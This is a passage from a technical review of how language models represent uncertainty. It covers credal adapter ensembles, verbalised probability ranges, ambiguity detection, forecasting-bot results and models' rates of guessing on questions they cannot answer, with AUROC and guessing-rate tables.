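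### Language models that commit or return a list

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply credal sets to language models in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They train five adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model for a task. The adapters differ in size, training speed and data sample. The lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters assign to an answer become its lower and upper probability.

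The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. If the adapters give "Paris" at least 0.55 and nothing else more than 0.45, it answers "Paris". If they give "Paris" anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and "Lyon" anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, it returns both. For open questions, it writes out the likely answers and groups those with the same meaning. It also adds the total probability of the answers it didn't write out to every upper bound, which makes it more cautious.

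On multiple-choice questions, the system committed 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the base model and the test, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On the open questions about a passage of text, it committed 31% to 48% of the time when given the right passage, and 4% to 8% of the time when Manchingal and colleagues replaced it with the wrong one.

They also compared several uncertainty scores by AUROC, using Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model:

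| Score | Finding the model's own errors, with a passage | Finding wrong passages | Finding the model's own errors, without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, entropy | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meaning in 16 sampled answers) | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.723 |
| Approximate Bayesian posterior for one adapter | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.789 |
| Same five adapters, averaged | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.777 |
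| Same five adapters, lower probability | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.833 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of imprecision because they use the same adapters. Keeping the lower probability helped in all three columns, but its advantage in accuracy was smaller. When each method's least confident 20% of answers to passage questions were excluded, accuracy on the rest was 85.0% for the credal version, 84.5% for the averaged version and 79.5% for the original model. Most of the gain over the original model therefore came from training five adapters. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, a measure of disagreement computed from the averaged adapters was better at detecting wrong passages.

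Manchingal and colleagues emphasise that their rule has no threshold to tune, but the choice of adapters also affects how hesitant the system is. Adding an adapter can only widen the ranges, so a designer who trains more adapters, or more varied ones, gets a more hesitant system. To test the ranges, the researchers sorted answers into 30 groups by confidence, and the observed accuracy fell inside the range in 24. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where the five adapters agreed too much.

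All five adapters share one base model, so they can also agree on a false belief that the base model learned. Agreement also has little to do with other things people care about. For example, the system with Gemma committed on 97% of harmful requests, because its adapters all agreed to refuse, and on 38% of harmless ones.

### Asking a model for a range

Asking the model directly takes fewer resources. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for the smallest plausible and the largest defensible probability that each answer is correct. They measure the model's ignorance as one minus the sum of the lower probabilities. With two possible answers, lower probabilities of 0.45 each give an ignorance of 0.1, even though the model favors neither answer, while lower probabilities of 0.1 each give an ignorance of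 0.8.

Yang and colleagues' clearest result comes from an artificial task. A model sees pairs of words in which a hidden rule has changed the letters, and must apply the rule to a new word. Some letters also switch to lower case at random, so several answers can be correct. As they increased the number of examples to 80, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed to match, but the uncertainty it stated as a single confidence figure stayed high. When they made the letter case more random, that uncertainty rose and the ranges hardly changed. The ranges thus separated missing knowledge from randomness, which the single figure combined.

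On real questions with one correct answer, they measured how well each kind of report picked out the model's errors, again by AUROC:

| Question set | GPT-5, single confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA (open questions) | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA (open questions) | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

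Ranges helped Gemini 2.5 Pro noticeably but made almost no difference to GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5 for its four best answers and using its confidence in the top one was simpler and worked better than ranges on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.873. Both models are more than a year old, so the benefit may differ for current models.

Of the methods Yang and colleagues tried for detecting ambiguous questions, the best was asking for betting prices that add up to exactly $1, which are ordinary precise probabilities. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model's answers are a poor guide to ambiguity, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give the same guess under every reading of a question. They count the different readings instead, without asking for answers. This raised the AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633, so the problem is far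 from solved.

Systems can also express imprecision in words, but words are less precise than ranges. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also compared the confidence expressed by five commercial language models with the models' accuracy, and found errors of up to 44%. A range such as "60% to 70%" is clearer, but a model that has learned to write ranges may be copying how people write them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify that a model's stated uncertainty is rational.

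### What systems do with precise probabilities

Forecasting contests show that AI systems can forecast well with precise probabilities alone. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared bots that gave such probabilities with professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

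This is good evidence that precise probabilities don't prevent excellent forecasting. It also weakens the argument that a system must represent its ignorance with a set of probabilities to handle messy, real-world evidence. But every question had a clear answer within months, and the contest could not reward a useful range, so DiGiovanni's objection that such forecasting records are a poor guide to the distant future still applies.

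Models differ much more in how they handle facts they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer:

| Model | Developer | Share of unknown questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
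| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the others from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...". Ordinary language models produce a single distribution over the next piece of text, so a model evidently doesn't need a credal set to decline most questions it can't answer.

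Incentives could explain much of the spread. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if p is at least k/(1 + k). If k is 0, it should always guess. If k is 1, it should answer when p is at least 0.5, and if k is 9, when p is at least 0.9. A precise probability is enough to apply this rule. Manchingal and colleagues derive the same rule with the lower probability in place of p. This makes the system more cautious at any given penalty, but a developer could also make it more cautious by raising the penalty.

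A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can detect its own ignorance. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. It also doesn't measure what a model tells people when it answers.

Ranges could still be useful in those answers, since "0.1 to 0.9" would suggest to a doctor that another test is worthwhile, and "0.5" alone would not. A Bayesian system could instead report how much each possible test result would change its estimate of 0.5. Once the test result is known, developers can score the revised probability with a strictly proper scoring rule.
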